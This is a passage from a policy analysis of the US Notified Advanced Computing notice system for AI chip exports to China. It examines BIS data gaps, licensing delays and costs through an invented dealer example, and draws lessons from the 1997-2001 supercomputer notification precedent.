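The clearest public evidence of results is still Nvidia's February 2024 statement that it had received no approvals. Without public totals for notices, clearances and refusals across all exporters, nobody outside the government can tell whether Nvidia's experience was typical. BIS might have refused every large order from Nvidia and cleared dozens of small ones from dealers like Ridgeway, or hardly anyone might have filed.

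The missing totals also make it impossible to tell how much a refusal accomplished. A refused exporter could apply for a license, and the buyer could turn to a product below the tier. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to track what refused buyers bought next.

A clearance rate for NAC notices would also be hard to interpret without quantities or values, as BIS's licensing data show. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS reviewed 3,934 license applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List between 2018 and 2023. BIS approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned the other 1,293, worth $545 billion. The approval rate was 67 percent by number but 38 percent by value, so a critic and a defender of the bureau could each cite a figure from the same data.

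Exporters also choose which sales to put forward. BIS said in a statement quoted by VnExpress that companies generally submit license applications with a better chance of approval. The same would apply to notices. A dealer who expected a refusal might never have filed, so a high clearance rate could mean that BIS was lenient or that exporters had learned what it would reject.

Confidentiality partly explains the lack of public information about NAC notices. Under the EAR, BIS can't publish information about license applications without approval from the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. Companies file NAC notices on the same form, with the same kind of commercial detail. But totals need not identify anyone, and BIS released its 2018 to 2023 licensing figures in summary form after a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

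Some members of Congress can get much more than totals. BIS confirmed in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that it provides protected information when the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for it. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the law covers "any information obtained in administering" the EAR. On that reading, a letter from one committee leader would be enough to obtain every NAC notice and its result.

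### Sales and uses outside the notices

Even with all the notices, officials would have known little about some transactions. The table continues the Lanting example with a few more invented events.

| Event | What BIS would learn |
|---|---|
| Ridgeway ships L40s from Oregon to Lanting | The details in the notice, then the date and value of each shipment from AES |
| A dealer in Singapore ships L40s to Lanting | The details in the notice, with an estimated quantity |
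| Ridgeway ships A10s, which are below the tier, to Lanting | An AES filing, but no notice |
| Ridgeway ships L40s to a Vietnamese-owned company in Hanoi under ACA | An AES filing under C68, but no notice |
| Lanting resells 50 L40s to a company across town | Nothing |
| Lanting rents its L40s to an AI startup overnight | Nothing |

Officials could therefore use customs data to find chips below the tier and exports under ACA after they had shipped from the United States. But they had no chance to review the sale first and no description of the end use. When the same goods shipped from a third country, officials had neither a notification nor a customs filing.

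Resale inside China was a more serious gap. Albanese told the White House budget office in 2023 that the notice requirement would not apply to transfers within China and Macau, so BIS left this gap open deliberately. ACA required a purchase order for each resale, but the document stayed with two Chinese companies, and BIS could have asked for it only if it already knew about the sale.

Exporters had to name the true end user, which partly answers this objection because it ruled out resales they knew about in advance. But a company can buy chips for its own use and sell them a year later, when it upgrades or runs short of cash. Anyone who checked Ridgeway's notice after such a sale would have found the wrong end user listed, even though the notice was accurate when filed.

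NAC notices also had no field for a cloud company's customers. A Chinese cloud company that bought L40s could truthfully name itself as the end user, even if other companies did all the computing. By contrast, applicants seeking case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy must give BIS a list of remote users. Officials could not learn from NAC notices which Chinese companies rented chips from foreign-owned data centers abroad, a gap BIS tried to narrow in November 2026.

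Section 740.8 did not require exporters to report delivery. An AES filing shows that a shipment left the country, but not that Lanting received it or installed the cards in its own building. BIS could investigate a buyer afterward and end its access to NAC by putting it on the Unverified List. But officials first needed a reason to be suspicious, and a notice that matched its customs filings did not give them one.

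Other US chip controls have similar gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that US chip controls depend on officials being able to verify how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The paper proposes building monitoring into the hardware, but hardware counters that could reliably measure a chip's use for this purpose still need years of development.

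### The licensing records of November 2026

Full license applications give officials more information than NAC notices do, so they are a useful test of how much a better filing would have helped. On November 19, 2026, Congress released an unusually detailed set of these applications. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

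The exact number of chips approved was 879,868, made up of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) adds that the approvals came from 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each, and that companies had requested 3,444,160 chips. The site credits the article to an "Automated Staff Reporter," so it is a weak source for the number of applications, but its other totals match the committee's.

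*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Reuters, 2026) lists approvals in the records from December 2025 through May 2026: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four account for 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. A NAC confirmation could likewise become outdated if officials changed their view of a buyer.

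The number of chips that arrived is much less certain. In records dated May 11, BIS listed them as "approved, not shipped." Reuters reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few." By November, Nvidia was reporting $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200 and related chips in China, after forecasting none in August. It also said it had since stopped shipping H200s there.

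At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that $2.4 billion in revenue would pay for 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved by May. The true share could be quite different, because the revenue may include other products and BIS kept approving buyers after May. Even so, the investor report gives more information about deliveries than the 21 license files do. BIS has long known that approvals overstate trade. In the statement VnExpress quoted, it said that licenses generally last four years and that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of them.

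The other weak point was the identity of the companies involved in a sale. The committee said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help it sell chips to Chinese companies. Its chairman, Brian Mast, named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, and called them fake. According to Inquisitr, the New York Times reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm responded to CNBC's requests for comment. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales through them, saying only that it would be a concern "if" it had. Nvidia said the shipments it made were legal and authorized.

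According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low" in every license application. Exporters have an obvious interest in giving that answer, so officials learned almost nothing from it. NAC did not require such a rating, and officials lost little without it. NAC's ban on distributors was also potentially stricter than what the committee found in the licensing files, since it kept some middlemen out of the notifications altogether. But NAC allowed intermediate consignees, and a smuggling front could have applied as an end user.

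### Could BIS review and follow up?

The release restarted an argument about how carefully BIS reviews AI chip sales. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list made up over 30 percent of the total, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. Meeks said the agency seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny."

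Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Rasgon said BIS had approved about one chip in four, so it was evidently not approving everything. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and BIS said that several agencies take part in its decisions.

The approval rate is weak evidence for Rasgon's view. Officials could cut every request by three quarters without learning anything about the buyers. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied in December 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, and that Tencent and its subsidiaries were eventually approved for 150,000 chips. This looks like a decision about quantity, which officials could make without knowing much about how Tencent would use the chips. McGuire's evidence is also limited. A buyer's presence on the Pentagon's list shows that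 officials accepted a risk, but they may have examined it closely first.

The comparison suggests that under NAC, officials could check a chip's specifications and an order's size much more easily than a buyer's honesty. They had 25 days for each notice, compared with the half year or more that Nvidia describes for the H200. The NAC chips were weaker and most orders were probably smaller, so a mistake would usually have mattered less. But a small order was more likely to come from a company that officials had never heard of. BIS already knew a great deal about Tencent, but the notice might have been most of the information it had about a firm like Lanting.

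## How much delay did notification add?

Before November 2023, exporters were free to sell L40s and RTX 4090s to China. NAC then added 25 days to a dealer's first sale to each customer. Applying for a license usually took about two weeks longer than that when BIS created the exception, and at least five weeks longer in 2025. But an exporter saved that time only if BIS cleared the notice, and for large orders the risk of refusal probably mattered more than the wait.

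### The official time limits

BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* divides its 90-day limit into stages. BIS has nine days to check an application and send it to other agencies, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If an agency misses that deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. BIS can therefore decide an undisputed application in about 39 days. The other 51 days are for disagreements, which go to a committee of officials, then to more senior ones, and finally to a board under the Secretary of Commerce.

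Under the official deadlines, a notice saved only 14 days compared with an undisputed license application. BIS planned to review notices with the same agencies that review license applications, so those agencies had less time to look at each sale.

### How long licenses really took

In fiscal year 2023, just before NAC took effect, BIS processed license applications in an average of 38 days. By 2025 the average was 62 days, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. The time a notice saved over an average license application had therefore grown from 13 days to 37.

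BIS puts the average for 2024 at 60 days, so most of the slowdown between those two averages seems to have come before the current administration took office. Critics of the administration often compare the two averages, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter also cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. Outsiders can't easily check the 60-day figure, because Warren was still asking BIS for its 2024 annual report.

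The averages also don't show how difficult 2025 was. BIS paused many license reviews around February 5, Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Bombarded With Questions* (2025). An industry official with more than two decades of experience told the publication, "I've never seen them stop like this." By June, BIS had lifted and reimposed the pause several times, the outlet reported in *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025). Even chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days to license in the first half of the year, according to industry data in a Bloomberg story that Transport Topics reprinted as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The story links the delays to staff departures and to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's insistence on being able to veto nearly every license. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there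 was no pause.

Companies reported much longer waits in two 2026 surveys. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed technology exporters between January and March for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half said their reviews averaged over 180 days. Among firms that named China as a main market, the median was 210 days. In July, the US-China Business Council found that two thirds of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

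These figures are consistent with BIS's average, which covers the 30,500 applications BIS finished in 2025, for every kind of product, and leaves out those still waiting. Each survey had only 31 respondents, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Still, several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while officials waited for instructions from BIS's leadership. An exporter of L40s to Chengdu therefore had reason to plan for more than 62 days.

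The table shows what each wait would have cost Ridgeway, the invented dealer in Oregon, if it had kept all 400 of Lanting's cards in a warehouse until it could ship them. The cards were worth $3.2 million, and the assumed financing cost is 10 percent a year.

| Route | Wait in days | Cost of holding the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping freely | 0 | $0 |
| NAC notice | 25 | $22,000 |
| License, average in fiscal 2023 | 38 | $33,000 |
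| License, average in 2025 | 62 | $54,000 |
| License, legal limit without pauses | 90 | $79,000 |
| License, median for China exporters in the CSIS survey | 210 | $184,000 |

BIS has not published a comparable average for NAC notices, so the 25-day figure is the official limit, not a measured wait. It is also unclear whether the 2025 licensing pause affected notices. Section 740.8 did not let BIS stop the 25-day count for a policy review, but officials could have met the deadline by refusing notices they had no time to examine.

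### The 2025 shutdown

A provision that BIS added in April 2024 made a lapse in government funding one of the few events that could stop the 25-day count. Funding lapsed on October 1, 2025, and the shutdown lasted 43 days.

If BIS had registered a notice on September 15, the count would have reached day 15 on September 30, stopped, and resumed on November 13. Day 25 would have moved from October 10 to November 22, for a total wait of 68 days. At the financing cost assumed above, holding $3.2 million of cards for that long would have cost about $60,000. A dealer who already had a confirmation number could have kept filling the customer's orders up to the approved total without another answer from BIS.

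The 90-day deadline for license applications had no equivalent pause, because the licensing rule does not list a funding lapse among the kinds of time it excludes. A decision on an application registered on September 15 was therefore still due by December 14, only 22 days after the November date for the notice. In practice, BIS says the shutdown slowed license reviews at the Commerce Department and its partner agencies. It does not say what happened to NAC notices, so exporters may have waited past the November date set by the regulation.

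### One buyer or many

The fixed wait mattered little to a dealer with one regular customer. Suppose Lanting ordered its 400 cards in eight lots of 50 over a year. Ridgeway would file one notice for the full quantity and wait 25 days before the first shipment. It could send the other seven lots as soon as the orders arrived, so the delay would average about three days per order. If Ridgeway filed while waiting for its own supplier to deliver the cards, the notice might add no delay.

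Now suppose five dealers sell the same number of cards to eight animation studios in China. Each studio buys ten cards at a time from whichever dealer is cheapest, and over the year it buys once from each dealer. All 40 sales are the first between that dealer and that studio, so the dealers must file 40 notices, and each sale waits 25 days.

The studios could avoid most of this delay if each stayed with one dealer instead of looking for the best price. The dealers would then need only eight notices, and 32 of the 40 orders could ship immediately. NAC therefore favored established suppliers even though its time limit was the same for everyone.

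Financing ten cards for 25 days costs the dealer only about $550. The greater risk is losing the sale to a studio with a deadline, since the studio could buy an RTX 4080 in China the same day without anyone notifying BIS. A license wouldn't help these dealers, because they would need to apply for each studio separately and would usually wait longer.

### The paperwork

In *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations*, a 2025 statement to the White House budget office, BIS expected only 76 filings a year for NAC and RFF combined. RFF is another exception, which covers certain chip factories. BIS assumed that each filing would take an exporter one hour, valued at $38, for a total of $2,888 a year across all exporters. It also assumed that reviewing each filing would take one hour of government time, valued at $42.

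A second official estimate is lower. In 2023 Albanese asked the budget office to clear the notices as part of the ordinary license application form. BIS estimated in an unrelated rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), that the form takes 29.7 minutes, which would cost about $19 per filing at $38 an hour.

Both estimates seem low for a first notice. Half an hour or an hour may be enough to fill in the form and attach a datasheet, but the exporter also has to work out the chip's performance density and find out who owns the buyer. Even if all this took 20 hours, the cost would be $760, which is small beside a $3.2 million order but nearly 1 percent of the price of an $80,000 sale of ten cards.

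The number of filings is more revealing than the cost because it is the closest thing to a public count of NAC notices. It equals a quarter of one percent of the license applications BIS processed in 2025. The five dealers in the example would account for more than half of those filings with only 400 cards. BIS says it adjusted its estimates after reviewing three years of responses, so the number may partly reflect how many notices it had received. The estimate isn't precise, since BIS put total filings under all the exceptions at 31,785 in one place and 26,841 in another. But if it is even roughly right, hardly anyone was using NAC for small sales to many buyers.

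BIS invited comments on these estimates in September 2025 and received none.

### What companies asked BIS to change

In December 2023, BIS turned down a request for a list of eligible chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls*.

BIS also ruled out a shared approval for each product. A single approval would have removed the need to repeat the same technical facts in the example's 40 notices, but BIS would still have wanted to examine each buyer.

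Exporters could settle some technical questions in advance by getting an official classification of the chip. In the 2023 rule, BIS said that this was not necessary but would help to limit technical concerns, because officials would already know the product.

When BIS corrected the rule in April 2024, it did not explain further what "designed or marketed" for data centers meant or how to tell where a company had its headquarters, according to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The answer to either question could decide whether a sale needed notice, so a cautious dealer might have waited 25 days, or paid a lawyer, for a sale that didn't need it.

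### The wait or the uncertainty?

Companies can plan around a wait of known length, and 85 percent of firms in the CSIS survey said they now build licensing delays into their sales planning. A possible refusal is harder to plan for. In *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, the law firm Kelley Drye told clients not to assume that clearance after 25 days would be routine.

Suppose the dealer expected a profit of 10 percent, or $320,000, on Ridgeway's order. The wait would cost it at most $22,000, about 7 percent of that profit, so the uncertainty was the greater cost if the chance of losing the sale to a refusal was higher than 7 percent. The refusal rate is unknown, but it could easily have been above 7 percent. BIS approved 85 percent of all license applications in fiscal 2023, and Nvidia reported in February 2024 that it had received no approvals for Chinese customers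 under NAC. A chipmaker such as Nvidia had even more to lose than a dealer because it had to commit to production long before delivery.

For a dealer with cards in stock and impatient customers, the wait was probably a bigger problem than the risk of refusal. The dealer could sell refused cards to someone else and lose little, but each sale gave the buyer 25 days to find another product. The surveys don't show how often buyers did so. More than half of the firms in the CSIS study had lost business because of delays, but those delays came from license reviews that often lasted six months or more.

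A refusal also added to the wait if the exporter then applied for a license. If *p* is the chance that BIS clears a notice and *L* is the number of days a license takes, an exporter who files a notice first can expect to wait:

25 + (1 − *p*) × *L* days

Applying for a license straight away takes *L* days, so filing a notice first saves time on average when *p*, the chance of clearance, is greater than 25 ÷ *L*. That chance had to be above 66 percent with the 38-day average of fiscal 2023, above 40 percent with the 62-day average of 2025, and above 12 percent with the 210 days in the CSIS survey. As licensing slowed, trying NAC first made sense even when BIS was likely to refuse.

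The calculation assumes the exporter could eventually get a license. For a small dealer facing a presumption of denial under the January 2026 policy, a cleared notice may have been the only realistic way to make the sale.

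## How did earlier US notification systems work out?

The closest precedent for NAC is a notice requirement that Congress created for mid-range computers in 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before shipping one to China or dozens of other countries, and several agencies then had ten days to object. They let 88 percent of the proposed sales go ahead and blocked most of the rest. But ordinary computers soon became as fast as the controlled ones, and the notices ended after three years.

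### Why Congress wanted notice

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like TPP, was a calculated maximum rather than a measured speed. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Officials had military or proliferation concerns about the 50 countries in Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

A sale to a Tier 3 country needed a license if the computer exceeded 7,000 MTOPS, or 2,000 if the buyer was military. Between those two levels, the exporter could ship without a license if it believed the buyer was civilian. Some exporters misjudged the buyer. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, Russia reportedly installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and one of Sun Microsystems' Hong Kong distributors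 allegedly sold a Sun computer that ended up at a Chinese military research institute.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked Congress to require licenses for everything above 2,000 MTOPS. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the House agreed, the Senate did not, and negotiators settled on notice as a compromise. President Clinton signed the compromise in November 1997 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998.

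The administration had opposed the idea. Its national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam." But William Reinsch, who ran Commerce's export controls, had told Congress that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week.

### Ten days to object

Suppose an exporter notified the Commerce Department that it wanted to sell a 3,000-MTOPS server to a bank in Shanghai, and Commerce registered the notice on March 2, 1998. Commerce had 24 hours to send the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If no agency objected in writing by March 12, the exporter could ship the server on March 13.

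If Commerce or any other reviewing agency objected, the exporter needed a license. Commerce then turned the notice into a license application, whereas under NAC the exporter would have to start again. The Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS, described the rest of the procedure in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). Exporters filed the notice on the license application form and checked the result in STELA. Nothing could pause the ten-day review period.

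Under the law's text in the U.S. Code, a sale was authorized if nobody objected in time, and a Defense Department objection had to come from an official at assistant secretary level. Although the bureau's rule told exporters to wait for confirmation that nobody had objected, an official who wanted to stop a sale still had to object in writing. Under NAC, by contrast, the exporter can't ship until BIS confirms that it may.

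### What happened to the notices

The best figures come from *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO counted 938 notices between February 3, 1998 and March 19, 1999, or about 16 a week.

| Destination | Notices | Cleared | Objections | Licenses granted after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 9 |
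| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 0 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 6 |
| Others | 207 | 195 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 101 | 16 |

Commerce returned the other nine notices as incomplete.

Agencies objected to about one in eight sales to China and more than half of those to India. Most of the objections to Indian sales followed from sanctions imposed after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications companies because, its officials said, the companies had close ties to the military. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, but Commerce did not consider this a valid reason.

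An objection usually ended the sale. Of the 101 resulting applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision. GAO says returning an application in effect blocked the export, since the agencies had already decided that it needed a license. Commerce returned some applications because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days, and others because the buyer had canceled or changed the order. In some cases the exporter shipped a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Nvidia later did something similar with the H20, a chip it designed to stay below the export control limits.

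It is uncertain how many of the 79 sales eventually went ahead, because Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications and relied on its licensing officers' memories. One officer told GAO that there had been very few.

Commerce's figures suggest that the pattern continued. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), 23 notices that had drawn objections ended in a license in fiscal year 1999, 5 in a denial and 113 in a returned application. The approval rate was 16 percent, the same as in GAO's data.

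GAO thought the process was working. It cited nine proposed sales (four to China, four to India and one to Israel) that drew objections even though the buyers had previously received computers without a license. Commerce replied that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. The Indian cases are weak evidence for GAO's view because the objections rested on new sanctions, not on anything the notices had revealed about the buyers. The Chinese cases are better evidence, although an agency only had to suspect a risk of diversion to object.

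Giving notice was much quicker for exporters than getting a license. Commerce's *High Performance Computers*, a 1998 review of the controls, says that license approvals for Tier 3 routinely took more than ninety days. Officials could also attach conditions to a license. All 16 licenses in GAO's data required the exporter to verify delivery and installation, the buyer to follow a security plan, and anyone wanting to transfer the computer to ask Commerce first. BIS can't attach conditions like these to a NAC confirmation.

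### Checking the computers afterward

Congress also ordered Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country, even if it had not needed a license. NAC has no such requirement.

In the first year, American companies exported 390 of these computers to Tier 3, and Commerce completed checks on 104. It checked 103 of the 199 outside China, but only one of the 191 in China.

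China had refused all such visits until June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. Another 82 arrived after the two governments had reached an arrangement, but without the Chinese end-user certificate it required. Commerce did not make exporters obtain those certificates until February 1999, so it was partly at fault for the 82 missed checks. It could have prevented them by having exporters request the certificate before shipment. Requests for the last three were pending.

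Even after the arrangement, China kept control of the visits. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), GAO's testimony to the Senate, lists China's conditions. China treated US requests as non-binding, had one of its own ministries do the checking, and admitted US officials only by invitation. It allowed no checks more than six months after a computer arrived.

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable, meaning officials had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the license or exception. However, the total left out an unfinished check that had found two computers with a military buyer. Commerce had traced the computers to a distributor, which somewhat supports BIS's later decision to keep distributors out of NAC notices.

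A favorable check also gave little evidence of how the computer was being used. Energy Department officials told GAO that a user could easily hide this. Inspectors could have examined the computer's internal data, but Johnson called that costly and intrusive and said it would take expert analysis.

Reinsch argued that the checks were a waste of money. In the bureau's *Commerce Report* (1999), he complained that officials had to visit every site "regardless of what business the end-user is in." More than half of the computers they had visited belonged to utilities, communications companies and financial firms. By January 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers too old to be controlled. Because the law required Commerce to check every buyer, it could not use the notices to check only the riskiest ones.

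### Why the thresholds kept rising

The government raised the notice level four times in about fourteen months. It also repeatedly raised the level at which civilian buyers needed a license. Those increases usually came a few months before the notice increases, because the government had to give Congress time to review changes to the notice level.

| From | Notice required above (MTOPS) | License required above (MTOPS) |
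|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| August 14, 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 30, 2000 | 12,500 | 28,000 |
| January 19, 2001 | 12,500 | 85,000 |
| February 26, 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 |
| March 20, 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

In March 2001 the notification and license thresholds met at 85,000 MTOPS. Exporters needed a license for computers above that level and neither a license nor notice for those below it, so the notification requirement no longer covered any computers. Two months earlier, it had covered its widest range.

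The administration justified each increase by saying it could no longer control machines at the old level. It based the new levels on manufacturers' forecasts. In August 2000 it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it chose a license level of 28,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the original rule, selling any of these to a Chinese civilian would have required at least a notice.

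GAO accepted that computers were improving quickly but criticized the justifications. Johnson told the Senate that officials had relied on anticipated rather than actual sales and had never defined "widely available." GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to the new level.

The same audit describes a more basic weakness, that buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had already used ordinary parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license level at the time. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that clusters were harder to run than single machines, but people in China and India had the skills to build them. GAO concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective. The following month, the Bureau of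 Export Administration cited clustering as one reason for the increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

Part of this problem came from American policy. Johnson noted that most suppliers of the processors and other parts were US companies, and that the government generally didn't control those parts. Exporters could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China.

The law behind the notices remained after they ended. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. The government replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006, and presidents kept sending Congress reports when they raised the level. In July 2026, *High performance computers* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, still contained a section on post-shipment reports for some computers going to Tier 3 countries.

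### Encryption: reviewing the product once

Encryption products are covered by a different system, License Exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the EAR. Companies can classify many common products themselves and then export them. For more sensitive products, such as some network equipment and encryption chips, the company sends BIS a technical description and can generally start exporting 30 days later. BIS can pause the 30-day period while it waits for more information.

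After that, the company can sell the product to most buyers in most countries, including China, without filing again for each one. Other sellers can rely on the same classification. Some government buyers still require a license, and companies must report sales of certain products twice a year. Officials therefore learn about many buyers only after the sale.

This would have greatly reduced the number of filings under NAC. One filing by Nvidia could have covered all 40 sales in the earlier example of dealers and animation studios.

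But a product review suits encryption better than AI chips, because much of the government's concern with encryption is how the product works, which doesn't change from one customer to the next. The buyer and the quantity matter more for a mid-range AI chip. The sales reports under License Exception ENC would be easier to copy for chips. If exporters had filed a report after each NAC shipment, officials could have seen how many chips a buyer actually received, including those shipped from a third country.

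### Which lessons apply to NAC?

The computer notices show that officials can use a short review to clear most sales and stop some. The notice requirement alone therefore doesn't explain why Nvidia reported no approvals under NAC by early 2024. The two systems' different treatment of silence from officials may be part of the explanation. Other explanations are that many of the computers went to banks and utilities, and that the orders were small. The returned applications from fiscal 1999 averaged about $149,000 each, while Nvidia was trying to supply a market worth billions of dollars a quarter.

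The older system also produced much better public evidence. Congress required annual reports on the exports and on every missed check, and it asked GAO to study the results. In January 1999, Commerce withheld its full report because it contained sensitive business information, but it published the main totals. GAO could then break down the notices by country without naming the companies. BIS could publish the same kind of figures for NAC.

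Follow-up checks would face the same obstacles in China. With AI chips, inspectors would also have to match individual graphics cards to the original shipment, because a company can take a card out of a server and sell it. Exporters of the older computers had to report serial numbers after shipping, but exporters filing a NAC notice have to give only the model and quantity.

The size of the market is harder to compare. BIS expected no more than 76 NAC notices a year, compared with an annual rate of more than 800 for the computers, so the number of notices should not have overwhelmed the agency. But one NAC notice could cover thousands of chips, and a mistake could matter far more. Checking every buyer would be easier than checking every chip, because a large order might go to a single data center.

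Hardware improvements have not undermined NAC in the same way. The government raised the computer levels because ordinary products had passed them, whereas BIS restated its chip limits unchanged in January 2025. A data-center chip doesn't become an ordinary consumer product just because a faster one exists. Gaming cards are the exception, since the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are both above the 4,800 limit. If cheaper cards also exceed it, BIS will have to choose between raising the limit and requiring notice for ordinary consumer goods.

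Companies can still get around the controls by clustering chips, but they have fewer chips to choose from because NAC covers chips as well as finished computers. A Chinese company that wants to avoid notification has to build its cluster from chips below the tier, so it must buy more of them and spend more on connecting them. Tencent's use of H20s to train a large model shows that this could work while Nvidia was free to sell those chips.
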